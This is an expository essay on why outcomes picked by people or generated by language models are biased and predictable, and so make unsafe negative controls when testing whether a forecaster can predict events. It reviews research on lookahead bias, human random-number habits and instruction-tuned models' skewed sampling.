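# Why human-chosen and model-generated "random" outcomes make unsafe negative controls

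## What is a negative control in a test of prediction, and what must its outcomes be like?

A negative control is a part of an experiment in which the researcher expects to find no effect. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, give the example of a laboratory that screens compounds to see whether they stop bacteria from forming a protective film. Some wells on the plate get no compound, so the film should grow freely in them. If it doesn't, something other than the compounds is hindering it, and the results from the rest of the plate may be unreliable.

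Tests of prediction can use the same check. Such a test measures whether a forecaster (a person or an AI system) can tell in advance how an event will turn out. The negative control, here called a control event, is an event that nobody could foresee. If the forecaster appears to foresee it, the test is faulty.

In an indirect test of prediction, the forecaster reports nothing, and the researcher infers the prediction from behaviour or from traces inside the system. Infant research has long used such tests. *The origins of time*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which infants of six to twelve months learn that certain pictures or sounds come before a reward on the left or right of a screen. The infants cannot say which side they expect, so the researchers record where they look before the reward appears. Measures like this can mislead. In a 2012 study of nine-month-olds, *Actions Seen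 through Babies' Eyes*, the infants' eye movements before an event and their looking time after it suggested different expectations.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) took a similar approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then fitted one hidden number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, that number correctly ranked the answers they had held back 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a forecast can be recovered from decisions alone, at least for strong models and yes-or-no questions.

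### Four rooms and a visitor

Suppose an assistant looks after a building with four meeting rooms. Each day, before a visitor arrives, the assistant gets one room ready by turning on the heating and putting water on the table. Nobody asks the assistant where the visitor will go. A researcher notes which room is ready, treats that as the assistant's prediction, and waits to see which room the visitor enters. A match counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of days with a hit.

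On most days the assistant has something to go on, such as the calendar or the visitor's habits. On a control day it should have nothing. Some person, model or device, the outcome maker, settles the room in a way that the assistant cannot know about. Suppose each room is equally likely and the choice has no connection with anything the assistant knows. Write $g_1$ to $g_4$ for the probabilities that the assistant prepares each room. Its chance of a hit is then

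$$g_1\cdot\tfrac14+g_2\cdot\tfrac14+g_3\cdot\tfrac14+g_4\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac14,$$

because the four $g$'s add up to one. This is the chance level, 25% here and $1/k$ for $k$ options. The assistant's own habits drop out of the sum. An assistant that prepares room 3 every single day scores 25% in the long run, and so does one that agonises.

Over 100 control days the expected count is 25 hits, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. Roughly 95% of such runs would land between 17 and 33. Forty hits would turn up by luck less than once in a thousand runs, so a researcher who sees forty should go looking for a cause. There are a few usual suspects:

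- Information leaked. The booking system wrote the room into a calendar that the assistant can read, an hour before the assistant set to work.
- The wording gave it away. The day's message said "your guest will enjoy the view", and only room 2 has one.
- The scoring was at fault. The assistant warmed two rooms, and a scorer who already knew where the visitor went counted the right one.

A count of eight hits should worry the researcher just as much, because misses that reliable require some connection between the assistant's choice and the visitor's room.

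*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), an epidemiology paper, gives two conditions for a valid control, both taken from earlier work. There must be no causal link between the control variable and the thing under study, and the control must be open to the same biases as the real comparison. For the four rooms, the first condition means that the assistant has nothing to predict from. The second means that a control day must otherwise run like any other day, with the same messages, the same calendar and the same scorer. If a control day had its own paperwork, it could show no leak even though information leaked on every ordinary day. Bots and colleagues also want researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result, which here means writing down "17 to 33" before the first visitor arrives.

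*Negative controls*, a paper on their concepts and caveats, points out two limits of even a good control: a failed control does not identify the bias that caused the failure, and two opposing biases can cancel out to produce a null result that looks reassuring. For example, if a leaky calendar raises the hit rate and a scorer throws out half the genuine hits, the average might well still be 25%, the rate expected by chance.

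### Events assumed to be unpredictable

A researcher can find a control event in the world and assume that nobody could have predicted it, or create one that is designed to be unpredictable.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, took the first way, in what is now an early piece of a large literature. Their worry was that a language model, asked to "forecast" some past year from documents of the time, might already have read how that year went. They split an outcome into two parts:

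$$Y_{t+1}=\mu(X_t;I)+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $X_t$ is the text that the forecaster gets, $I$ is the information it may use, $\mu$ is the best forecast anyone could make from the two, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the remainder, which Sarkar and Vafa call the irreducible error. By definition, nothing available at time $t$ correlates with this error. If a model's forecasts do correlate with it, the model must be using information outside $I$. They define lookahead bias as this correlation.

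Using the definition requires an outcome that is nearly all irreducible error. Sarkar and Vafa chose very close elections to the US House of Representatives, which political scientists often treat as coin flips. They took 732 contested races from 2014 to 2022 and gave Llama 2 short biographies of the two leading candidates in each. They told it to use only information from before election day and had it complete a sentence with the name of the likelier winner. In races with margins of 0.5 to 2%, the model was right 70 to 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The model named its picks directly, but Sarkar and Vafa had to infer where its success came from.

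How much that proves depends on whether close House races really are coin flips, and there was already some evidence that they are not. Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, studied House races from 1942 to 2008. In the 85 races with a margin under half a percentage point, the party that already held the seat won 59 times, or 69%. *Congressional Quarterly* magazine's pre-election ratings favoured one party in 44 very close races, and that party won 31 of them. A forecaster who always picked the party holding the seat, without knowing any results, would have done nearly as well on those races as Llama 2 did on the races it was tested on.

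Even so, leakage is probably still the best explanation for most of Llama 2's success. The incumbent's edge fades quickly as margins widen. By Caughey and Sekhon's counts, always backing the incumbent would have scored 64% on races within one point and 57% on races within two, well short of 70 to 80%. The edge may also have been due to chance. In *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, the 2015 paper on which Sarkar and Vafa rely, Eggers, Fowler and colleagues looked for it in other periods of House elections, in other American races and in nine other countries, and found it nowhere else. But Sarkar and Vafa report no score for a forecaster that just backs incumbents, so nobody can say how much of the gap above 50% is due to leakage. They claim only that leakage is guaranteed under their assumptions, and the problem lies in those assumptions.

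The result also does not show how the leak occurred. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the inputs from leakage through the model's weights, which happens when the model has been trained on the benchmark's contents. Sarkar and Vafa are concerned with leakage through the weights. But they downloaded the biographies from Ballotpedia and do not mention using versions from before each election, so an updated page might have revealed the winner.

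Their other experiment rests on a safer assumption. They gave Llama 2 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it what risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers. That term did not exist when the calls took place, so the model could not have produced it by reasoning well about business risk.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) later tried to measure the memory itself in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave a model only a firm's name and a date, and measured how much probability it assigned to "up" or "down" rather than "unknown". That probability fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended.

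An assumed chance level can be wrong even when the forecaster cannot remember the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested language models whose training text stops at a fixed date. They asked the models whether US economic growth in a given quarter had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model whose training text stopped in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. The study also asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, and a set of models that could not know the answers scored 0.79 on 31 items. Arunkumar and colleagues attributed the growth scores to the models' prior leanings about dates and eras, but could not work out which leaning was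 responsible for the interest-rate score.

If they had assumed that a model with no memory of the outcomes would score 0.5, they would have mistaken these leanings for memory. They avoided this by comparing each suspect model with memory-free models on the same questions. This works, but it requires a second forecaster that certainly doesn't know the outcomes and is otherwise much like the first, and nobody has one for most AI systems.

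An outcome designed to be unpredictable avoids the problem. For example, the visitor could draw one of four numbered balls from a bag after the assistant has finished its work. This still assumes that the balls feel alike and that nobody peeks, but those assumptions concern an object the researcher can inspect, whereas the view that elections are like coin flips rests on eighty years of American politics.

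### Uniform, independent, unpredictable

People call the ball from the bag "random", a word that can refer to three properties that don't always occur together. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a random sequence of bits as the result of flipping a fair coin. *Statistical Tests for RNGs* (Sinha Roy, 2022) explains that each side of the coin has a probability of exactly one half and that the flips do not depend on one another. Those are two of the three properties, and a control event needs all three.

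Outcomes are uniform when each option comes up equally often in the long run. Suppose the visitor's rooms over eight days are

1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Each of the four rooms comes up a quarter of the time. But an assistant that has noticed the order will get every room right from the fifth day on, so the sequence is useless as a negative control.

This rota lacks independence. An outcome is independent if it does not depend on earlier outcomes or on the surrounding circumstances, which are easy to forget. Suppose the outcome maker tends to send visitors to the sunny room on cold mornings. The list of rooms may show no pattern from one day to the next, so a statistician with only the list would pass it, but an assistant that sees frost on the window can use it to help predict the room. Independent outcomes also need not be uniform. If a loaded die sends half of all visitors to room 3, its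 outcomes are independent, but an assistant that always prepares room 3 will score 50%.

An outcome is unpredictable only relative to a particular forecaster. Given everything the assistant knows that morning, each room must have a probability of one quarter. If a researcher rolls a fair four-sided die a hundred times on Friday and saves the results in a folder the assistant can open, the outcomes are uniform and independent, but the assistant can still score 100%. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, 2005) makes much the same point about passwords. A password may consist of ordinary words so that people can remember it, as long as it stays very hard to guess.

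Unpredictability in this strict sense is the property that matters, and it implies the others as far as they are needed. If each room has a probability of one quarter given everything the assistant knows, then each room also has a probability of one quarter overall, and nothing the assistant has seen, including past rooms, can help it predict the room.

It is also the hardest to check, because it is a property of the process that produces the list, not of the list itself. A fair four-sided die produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 with a probability of one in 65,536, the same as any other list of eight rooms. Statistical tests can catch a badly skewed process, given enough of its output, but passing them doesn't prove that a process is unpredictable. Some common software generators pass standard tests even though anyone who has seen a stretch of their output can work out the rest. *A Statistical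 Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) states that no set of tests can certify a generator for a particular use. The safest source is therefore cryptographic randomness, which is output that no feasible computation can predict better than chance without the secret seed or the physical source behind it.

### May a person or a model choose the room?

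A hundred control days need a hundred room numbers, and the easiest way to get them is to pick them. The researcher can write down a number each morning or ask a language model for "a random room from 1 to 4". Neither has told the assistant anything, so the assistant seems to have no basis for predicting the room.

The concern is that a picker has habits. If the picker favours room 3 and the assistant happens to favour it too, the hit rate will rise above 25% without any leak, cue or scoring error, and the researcher will look for a fault that doesn't exist. These habits can be strong. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model answered heads 84% of the time when asked in English to simulate a fair coin.

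No published study appears to have run the same indirect test of prediction with chosen outcomes and then with randomly drawn ones, which would address the question directly. The closest is probably *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), in which models play a version of matching pennies, a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one arm, each model can call a tool that returns random numbers, up to four per decision, and can choose whether to follow the result. This compares choices made with and without a randomiser, but the models are players, and nobody is trying to infer a hidden forecast. The evidence on the four-room question therefore has to come from research on how people and models choose numbers, from guessing games, and from earlier prediction experiments, some of which went wrong because they used chosen outcomes.

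## How do outcomes chosen by people depart from chance?

People depart from chance in different ways when they pick a single number and when they pick a long series. The single pick is the simpler case, and its bias is much more lopsided.

### One number from each person

For a paper published in 1976, the Yale psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for "the first number that comes to mind between 0 and 9". They pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies, for a total of 1,770. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, reports that 28.4% of these people chose 7, nearly three times the 10% expected from a fair draw. Grigoriev (2024), in *Indicators of the human origin of numbers*, a review of this research, adds that only 2.2% chose 1. The polling company YouGov found much the same in Britain, where a third of people picked 7 from the numbers 1 to 10.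 It made little difference whether respondents wrote the number down or chose it from a list.

A forecaster needs no information about any of these people to do well. Guessing 7 every time is enough.

Kubovy and Psotka's other results count against the idea that people choose 7 simply because they like its cultural associations, such as the days of the week and the deadly sins. When they changed the range to 6 to 15, only about 17% chose 7, according to the writer Ian Leslie. When the person asking mentioned 7 as an example of a possible answer, its share fell to 16.6%, Grigoriev reports. Of 166 people who had to pick a number from 20 to 29, 27.7% chose 27, but of 139 who had to pick one from 70 to 79, only 15.5% chose 77.

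Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. A 7 doesn't look spontaneous if the questioner has just mentioned it, and 77 looks trite. They conjectured that 7 normally looks spontaneous because it is the only digit left after excluding the endpoints 0 and 1, the traditional midpoint 5, and two familiar groups (2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 6, 9).

That explanation may be too neat, since someone who already knows which digit people favor can usually find a rule that singles it out. The broader claim about spontaneity has better support because it explains why people sometimes choose 7 less often, which a simple preference for 7 does not.

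Small changes of wording matter too. When Kubovy asked people in 1977 for the first "one-digit number" that came to mind, 18.0% chose 1, compared with 2.2% of those asked for the first "digit". The word "one" had apparently prompted the choice. So the figures for ten digits don't apply directly to the building with four meeting rooms. People will probably have a favourite room, but we can't tell from those figures which room it is or how strongly they favour it.

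### A series from one person

A researcher who writes down a room every morning for a hundred days can fit each new choice to the earlier ones, unlike a passer-by who chooses only once.

People's preference for a favourite outcome almost disappears over a long series. In *Exploring number space by random digit generation*, Loetscher and Brugger (2007) re-examined 16 experiments in which 488 people imagined rolling a die 66 times and called out the results, usually one per second. Participants gave an average of 33.7 small numbers (1, 2 or 3), compared with the 33 expected from a fair die. This small-number bias appeared in all 16 experiments, so it is almost certainly real, but it raised the share of small numbers only from 50% to 51%.

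Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found a bias of about the same size in 134 adults who each chose 100 numbers from 1 to 10. On average, the adults chose 51.3 numbers from 1 to 5 and 48.7 from 6 to 10, and they chose 1, 2 and 3 especially often. The 225 children in the data favoured 6 to 10 instead.

The small-number bias is compatible with the preference for 7, one of the larger digits, because the two appear in different tasks. A passer-by who gives a single number has nothing to balance it against, so they will say 7 if it seems the most spontaneous answer. Someone who gives a hundred numbers would notice if they said 7 every fourth time, and a series full of 7s would not look spontaneous. People therefore spread their choices fairly evenly over a series, with a slight tilt towards small numbers.

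At first, people spread their choices more evenly than chance would. In *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, Angelike and Musch (2024) had 830 people click on 200 digits from 1 to 9, one every 1.5 seconds, and compared the results with digits generated from atmospheric noise. Over the first 20 digits, the nine digits appeared more evenly in people's sequences than in the noise-generated ones, but the difference disappeared over the full 200.

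Human-chosen series depart from chance mostly in their order, and the best-documented departure is repetition avoidance. In a random series of 25 digits, each digit after the first has a 90% chance of differing from the one before it, so about 8% of such series ($0.9^{24}$) contain no immediate repeat. Grigoriev reports that when Philip Boland and Kevin Hutchinson asked students to write series of this length, 70% of the students produced no immediate repeat. The students also split their digits too evenly between the lower and upper halves of the range. In 49% of the series, 12 or 13 of the 25 digits came from the lower half, the most even split possible, compared with about 31% expected by chance.

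When people avoid repeating outcomes, this helps a forecaster more if there are fewer options. If the person choosing never repeats the last outcome, the forecaster can rule it out and guess among the remaining $k-1$ of $k$ options. This raises the hit rate from 11.1% to only 12.5% with nine digits, but from 25% to 33% with four rooms and from 50% to 100% with a coin.

People making up coin flips switch between heads and tails more often than the 50% expected by chance. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) reprints figures from a 1997 study by Rapoport and Budescu, in which people switched just under 60% of the time on average, and 70% of the time after three heads in a row.

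Kleinberg and colleagues also recruited their own participants, whose flips were closer to a real coin's. The participants switched between heads and tails on 52.7% of flips, and that rate hardly changed after three heads in a row. This may be because the researchers had told them they would be paid only if their flips didn't look obviously human. They still produced too few long runs of heads or tails and too few strings with many more of one side than the other, and they began with heads 57% of the time.

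### Where the habits come from

One explanation is that people have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version, in which people expect coin flips to balance out, so that a tail must follow too many heads and the totals end up about equal.

In a 2002 model by the economist Matthew Rabin, people treat each coin flip as if it were a ball drawn from an urn and not put back. Suppose the urn starts with four heads and four tails. After one head, three heads and four tails remain, so the chance of tails seems to be $4/7$, or 57%. After three heads in a row, it seems to be $4/5$, or 80%. A person who thinks this way and tries in good faith to imitate a coin will switch too often, produce runs that are too short, and balance heads and tails too evenly. The urn is refilled from time to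 time, which keeps the effect from building up forever.

The other explanation is that the task is hard. The person has to remember which numbers have already come up, think of a new one, check that it doesn't make the series look too regular, and resist habits such as counting. Sexton and Cooper (2014), in *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation*, review the evidence for this view. People count more (4, 5, 6) when they have to answer faster. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain also made people count more, but had no significant effect on how evenly they used the options. People also find it harder to use a larger set of options evenly, unless they have the options in front of them.

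It is difficult to see why a mistaken idea of randomness would vary with the speed of a metronome. Sexton and Cooper accept that such an idea may contribute a constant bias, but argue that it can't explain these changes.

The two explanations probably account for different habits. The researcher with the meeting rooms has all morning to choose, which should reduce the counting but won't change the belief that sending a third visitor in a row to room 2 would look wrong. A good memory may even make the choices less random, because avoiding repeats requires remembering earlier choices. Grigoriev cites a hypnosis experiment as evidence that poorer memory can make a series more random.

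### How well can a forecaster predict the next choice?

A series can be obviously human even if its next digit is hard to predict. In Angelike and Musch's comparison, a single statistic, how often digits recur at a short distance, was enough to tell human series from noise 96% of the time. That classification used 200 digits at once, whereas a prediction has to get a single digit right.

Kleinberg and colleagues measured this for coin flips. They asked online workers to imitate a fair coin by typing strings of eight flips, with 30 seconds for each string. Most workers were asked for 50 strings. After excluding everyone who had typed the same string more than five times, the researchers had 21,975 strings from 471 people. They then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven.

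The researchers' best method was a lookup table. For each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips, they recorded how often heads came next in nine tenths of their data, then used that share as their forecast for the remaining tenth. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The table's error was 0.2439, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

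Squared errors are hard to picture, but they put a limit on the hit rate. Write $p$ for the true probability of heads after a given start. If the table had every $p$ exactly right, then

$$0.25-\text{error}=\text{average of }\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The left side is 0.0061, and its square root is 0.078. The average distance between $p$ and one half can't be larger than that, so a forecaster who always picks the more likely outcome will be right at most about 58% of the time. The real limit may be a percentage point or so higher, because each entry in the table is estimated from only about 150 strings.

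Most of this small gain comes from people's wish for balance. In their updated version of the study, Fudenberg and colleagues found that the number of heads in the first seven flips, without their order, yields 59% of the achievable improvement. The last four flips, in order, yield 36%. Rabin's urn model yields a surprisingly low 10%, so the simple idea that people expect coins to correct themselves leaves much of the structure in their departures from chance unexplained.

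The table also pools all 471 people, so it leaves out patterns specific to individuals. With digits, these individual patterns are considerable.

Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, asked 20 students to call out two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9, one digit per second. They used one series to learn which patterns a student favoured, then predicted the other by guessing the digit that would complete the most familiar pattern. They also counted near matches between patterns, because people tend to reuse a pattern with a digit added or swapped. Random guesses would be correct 11% of the time, and always guessing the student's most common digit was correct 14% of the time. Predictions based on the previous seven digits were correct 27% of the time on average, and 46% of the time for the most predictable student.

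One student's series also helped to predict another's, though less well. Schulz and colleagues attributed this to rules that most people share, such as avoiding repetition. So a forecaster can predict a new person's choices better than chance if it has learned how people generally try to be random.

A later paper makes it clearer where the edge comes from. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, took the series from their 830 participants and gave each digit $i$ a weight at every step:

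$$w_i=\exp\left(\epsilon r_i+\delta d_i+\beta\log_2 g_i\right).$$

The chance of choosing a digit is its weight divided by the sum of all nine weights. For digit $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if choosing it would repeat the last digit and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is its distance on the keypad from the last digit, and $g_i$ is the number of turns since the person last used it. $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $\beta$ describe how strongly a given person responds to each of these three factors.

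With repetition and distance alone, the model predicted the next digit correctly 15.9% of the time. Adding $g_i$ raised this to 26.5%, so the most useful predictor of a person's next digit is how long ago each digit last appeared. Angelike and Musch fitted the three numbers to the same series they predicted, which somewhat inflates the accuracy. But the result is very close to the 27% from the 2012 study, which predicted series that had not been used for fitting.

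The average $\beta$ was 0.77, so doubling a digit's wait roughly doubles its weight. Suppose visitors chose meeting rooms the same way, and the last four went in turn to rooms 2, 4, 1 and 3. Ignoring distance, the average values give room 2 a 43% chance of coming next and room 3, which the last visitor used, a 6% chance. This is a rough extrapolation, since choosing a room once a day is not much like clicking a digit every second and a half. Still, an assistant that prepares whichever room has been empty longest could be right far more than 25% of the time without knowing anything about the visitor.

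People also keep their own habits from one series to the next. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, collected two series of 300 digits from each of 115 people, 40 minutes apart, and tried to tell pairs of series by the same person from pairs by different people. Their method reached an AUC of 96.5%, which means it would rate a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair 96.5% of the time.

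Preferences for single digits accounted for most of that, giving 91.8% on their own. People use the digits quite evenly over a long series, but these preferences probably still identify them because a person tends to favour the same digits again, while a fair draw of 300 digits is uneven in a different way each time. Birth dates, phone numbers and postcodes did not explain the preferences. Twenty people came back after a week, and the method recognised them nearly as well as before, although a modest decline could go unnoticed in a group that small.

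An AUC of 96.5% for recognising an author means that a forecaster who has seen a few hundred of someone's choices has learned something that will probably still be useful a week later. The figure is not the percentage of that author's digits that anyone can predict.

The table below compares the kinds of choice on one scale. Its last column gives the number of control events needed for the expected surplus of hits to reach two standard deviations. This number is $4p_0(1-p_0)/(p_1-p_0)^2$, where $p_0$ is the chance level and $p_1$ is the hit rate.

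| What people choose | What the forecaster does | Chance level | Hit rate | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit from 0 to 9, a new person each time | Always guesses 7 | 10% | 28% | 11 |
| The next digit from 1 to 9 in a series | Uses the person's patterns and last seven digits | 11% | 27% | 16 |
| The next digit from 1 to 9 in a series | Always guesses the person's most common digit | 11% | 14% | about 470 |
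| The eighth of eight coin flips | Uses the first seven flips | 50% | at most about 58% | about 160 |
| The first of eight coin flips | Always guesses heads | 50% | 57% | about 200 |
| An imagined roll of a die | Always guesses that it will be 1, 2 or 3 | 50% | 51% | about 9,000 |

When many people each make one pick, their picks are strongly predictable. Long series of digits are too, if the forecaster can see the earlier ones. Either could ruin a negative control in under twenty events. Imagined coin flips are only slightly predictable, and the small-number bias is too weak to matter in any test of ordinary size. But a slight bias is harder to catch. Over 100 imagined flips, a forecaster with a 58% hit rate would typically get about 58 right, and a researcher who had set 40 to 60 as the acceptable range in advance would see nothing wrong.

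## How do outcomes generated by language models depart from chance?

A language model asked for "a random room from 1 to 4" can answer differently each time because its answers involve a random draw, but the four rooms usually have far from equal odds of being chosen.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a short number. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A program called the decoder then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

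$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that users can often change.

Suppose the scores for the four meeting rooms are 0, 2, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the rooms have probabilities of 3%, 25%, 68% and 3%. The decoder samples fairly from these probabilities, but a forecaster that always guesses room 3 will be right 68% of the time. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 11%, 30%, 49% and 11%, which are flatter but still far from uniform. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* that a fair result requires the model to assign the right probabilities and the decoder to preserve them.

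### One number per request

Most researchers estimate the odds that a model will give each number by asking for a number many times and counting the answers. Ansari instead calculated the odds for 18 lines of open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The task was to choose a random integer between 1 and $N$, with $N$ from 5 to 100.

The calculation has to allow for the fact that "1" is also the beginning of "17". For each number $n$, Ansari took two spellings $v$ (with and without a space in front), multiplied the probabilities of their tokens, and multiplied again by the probability that the model would stop there:

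$$P(n)=\sum_{v}\Big[\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{prompt},v_{<i})\Big]\,P(\text{stop}\mid \text{prompt},v).$$

Dividing each result by the total for all $N$ numbers makes the probabilities add up to one. As a check, Ansari collected 5,000 real answers from one small model. The most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to the calculated probability of 57.9%.

Ansari then measured how far each model was from a fair draw, using the total variation distance:

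$$\text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n)-\tfrac1N\right|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) from uniform is the share of the probability that would have to move for all $N$ numbers to become equally likely. It is 0 for a fair draw and $1-1/N$ for a model that always gives the same number. A forecaster who always guesses the model's most frequent number can exceed the chance hit rate of $1/N$ by at most the TV.

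In 15 of the model lines, Ansari compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. Nearly all public chat systems are instruction-tuned. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned version was further from uniform in all 15 pairs, with a median distance of 0.74, compared with 0.20 for the base models.

Google's Gemma 3 4B changed the most with tuning. The base model gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, slightly below the 3.3% of a fair draw. In the tuned model, the probability of 17 rounded to 1.000 when Ansari fixed the start of the reply as "Answer:". No commonly used decoder setting would make the tuned model usable for generating random outcomes.

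Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs of base and tuned models and lowered it in five. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probability of 17 fell from 18% to less than 0.1%, while that of 15 rose to 99%. So a researcher can't predict a tuned model's most likely number from its base model.

The numbers that tuned models avoid are more consistent. Base models returned 1 and $N$ about 30 to 60% as often as an average number in between, while tuned models almost never returned them, even when the range was only 1 to 5. If the same held for the four meeting rooms, a forecaster could rule out rooms 1 and 4 and guess right at least half the time. Unlike base models, tuned models also avoided round numbers. In the range from 1 to 100, the typical tuned model gave almost no probability to multiples of 10. A preference for odd numbers was less reliable. In that same range, 27 of 33 tuned configurations had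 it, but a third of them preferred even numbers when the range ended at 20 or 30.

The decoder adds little to these departures from chance. A common setting that discards the least likely tokens before sampling raised the TV by a median of only 0.035.

All of Ansari's models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the results came from one English request. Researchers can't see all the probabilities of the large commercial models, so they have to count answers instead. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They asked it for a uniform random choice in five formats, 200 times each. For three of the formats, they then repeated the request but told the model not to give the answer it had given most often.

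| Request | Favourite answer | Its share | Chance level | New favourite once the first was forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% | 37 (52%) |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% | 3 (71%) |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 4% | K (16%) |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% | not tested |
| Decimal from 0 to 1 | average of 0.55 | – | – | not tested |

The decimals all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, so none came from the bottom or top fifth of the range. When its most common number was forbidden, the model never gave it, but mostly gave one other number instead. With 42 forbidden, a forecaster that guesses 37 is still right 52% of the time.

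GPT-4o seems to have responded to a request for a distribution as if it had one correct answer. When Jang and colleagues asked it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. With the first instruction, the log-probability of A was 14.75 higher than that of B, so the odds of A were about 2.5 million to one. Turning this gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of $14.75/\ln(7/3)$, or about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. Without any instruction about percentages, the gap was only 6.5, so asking for the split made the output less random.

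Newer models differ widely in how far they depart from chance. Jang and colleagues repeated the request for a number from 1 to 100 with five of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91%, Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89%, and DeepSeek's V3.2 answered 1 in 33%. GPT-5.4 came much closer to chance than the others. Its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls, and it used 59 of the 100 numbers, compared with about 87 expected from 200 fair draws. However, when the range was 1 to 5, which is closer to the number of choices in most control events, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 46% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

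### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Prompting could explain part of the difference between base and tuned models in Ansari's comparison, because the two kinds of model need different prompts. The prompts for base models began with two worked examples, while those for tuned models presented the request in a chat format.

Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version, then added different proportions of that difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average total variation distance (TV) from five requested distributions was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

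Not every kind of extra training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on a large amount of computer code stayed as close to the requested distributions as its base model. OLMo-2's developers have released the model at each stage, and its outputs moved further from the requested distributions with every stage of post-training. These results and Ansari's 15 pairs are strong evidence that instruction tuning greatly worsens the problem, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same comparison for the largest models, whose base versions are mostly unavailable.

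It is less clear which part of the tuning is responsible. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding a single answer teaches a model to repeat the best one. This is plausible, since most instructions have a best answer, but they haven't tested it. The effect also appeared in a Mistral model whose tuning reportedly used only example answers, not rewards.

### Many numbers in one response

A researcher who needs outcomes for 100 control days can send 100 separate requests or ask for all 100 at once. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, compared these methods on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 15 distributions, ranging from a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time to several complicated curves. Each model generated 1,000 values in one response and another 1,000 in separate requests. It passed if a statistical test did not distinguish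 its values from the requested distribution at the 1% level. A true random generator would pass this test 99% of the time.

When models generated many values in a single response, the median model passed for one of the 15 distributions and the best passed for six. When they generated each value in a separate request, ten of the eleven models passed for none, and the other passed only for the 70/30 coin. For uniform decimals from 0 to 1, the average distance values would have to move to match the target was at least 0.15 for every model in separate requests, compared with about 0.01 for the best single response. Always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25.

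Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model has access to its earlier values. In a long response, it can use them to generate values that have appeared too rarely so far, but in separate requests nothing offsets its bias towards certain values. Making more requests doesn't reduce this bias, but only measures it more precisely.

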